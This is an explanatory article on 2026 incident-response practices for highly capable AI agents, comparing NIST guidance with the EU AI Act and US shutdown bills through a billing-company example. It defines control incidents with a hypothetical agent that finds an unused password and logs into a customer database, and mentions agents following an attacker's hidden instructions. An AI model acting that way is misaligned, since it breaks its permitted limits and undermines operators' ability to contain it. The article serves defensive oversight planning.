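In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses the term "SI agents" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

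Much of the advice would suit the billing company, which should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, write a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, automate its enforcement, and run drills. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm containment before the agents resume work. Restarting at 2:30 a.m. because the charges have stopped wouldn't be enough, since the agents could still have a working password.

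But the practices deal with one kind of failure, the control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define this as an incident in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or safeguards around its work. An agent that found an unused password and logged into the customer database would qualify. The misread billing plan probably wouldn't, because the agents stayed within their permissions and followed a bad plan that nobody had corrected. An agent that followed an attacker's hidden instructions wouldn't count as the main cause of a control incident either. The company should prepare for all three, since customers can lose money in any of them.

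The documents have very different standing:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Final and voluntary, under revision |
| Generative AI profile, AI 600-1 | Final and voluntary |
| AI 800-4, on monitoring | Final report, with no requirements |
| Incident practices | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| Agent identity and authorisation | Concept paper, comments closed on 2 April |
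| Control overlays for agents | In development, so check for a final version |
| Profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note, released on 7 April |
| Attacks on agents and ways to reduce them | Draft, comments open until 18 December |

The last of these is a draft classification of attacks that NIST (2026) released on 9 November. It should help engineers and auditors use the same words for the same attack. It won't contain a procedure for stopping an agent, because NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides.

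### How does this compare with the EU's rules?

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary and usable now, binding only through a contract or another rule |
| Scope of the oversight rules | High-risk systems | Any AI system an organisation chooses to include |
| Stopping | A person can intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Somebody can supersede, disengage or deactivate the system, and it can fail safely |
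| Time allowed for a stop | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but response times belong among the safety measurements |
| Evidence | Technical documentation, instructions for use, automatic logs and an assessment of conformity | Whatever the organisation documents, or its customer demands |

Article 14 of the EU rules lists what the human overseer must be able to do, including overriding a single output. NIST is less precise about the overseer but more precise about the surrounding organisation, covering thresholds, assigned responsibilities, backups and conditions for restarting. A company that wants to be able to halt its pipeline at night needs both, because someone on shift must have a stop button and the authority to press it.

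The biggest difference between NIST's framework and the EU Act is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Under NIST's framework, each organisation sets its own tolerance. If the billing company had decided that 2,000 wrong charges were tolerable, its halt on the billing night would have been fast enough. Under the EU Act, a company can't make unfair hiring acceptable by declaring a high tolerance for it. A customer such as the bank can partly close this gap by writing the tolerance into the contract.

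A company under both sets of rules could use much of the same evidence for each. A drill that records when the alert arrived, when the last charge went out and what state the records were in would support MEASURE 2.6 and help show that the system halts safely under Article 14. But following NIST's framework doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

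### US proposals to shut down a developer's model

Between the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 and September, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. None appears to have become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

California's executive order of 18 September has a different status because a governor's order takes effect without a vote. However, such an order directs the state's own agencies and can't by itself require a private company to install a stop control, although agencies can put conditions in supplier contracts.

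The debate in Congress is mainly about whether the biggest developers can shut down their own models. That is a much broader action than halting one operator's pipeline, and it wouldn't necessarily stop the harm. If the provider had switched off the model at 2:10 on the billing night, the charges would have continued, because the new billing software no longer needed the agents.

A provider's shutdown could cause damage if it came halfway through the migration. The agents would stop with 20,000 records in each format, and the engineer couldn't ask them to finish or undo the work. The provider would have no way of knowing this, since it serves many customers. If Congress requires developers to have a shutdown switch, operators will have to prepare for shutdowns that someone else triggers.

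NIST's framework covers part of that preparation. Its GOVERN 6.2 outcome calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers, and MANAGE 2.1 asks organisations to consider workable non-AI alternatives. The billing company could keep its old software ready until it has confirmed that the new charges are correct. It could also run one of its restore drills with the model disconnected, to find out before a real failure whether the restore program needs an agent's help.
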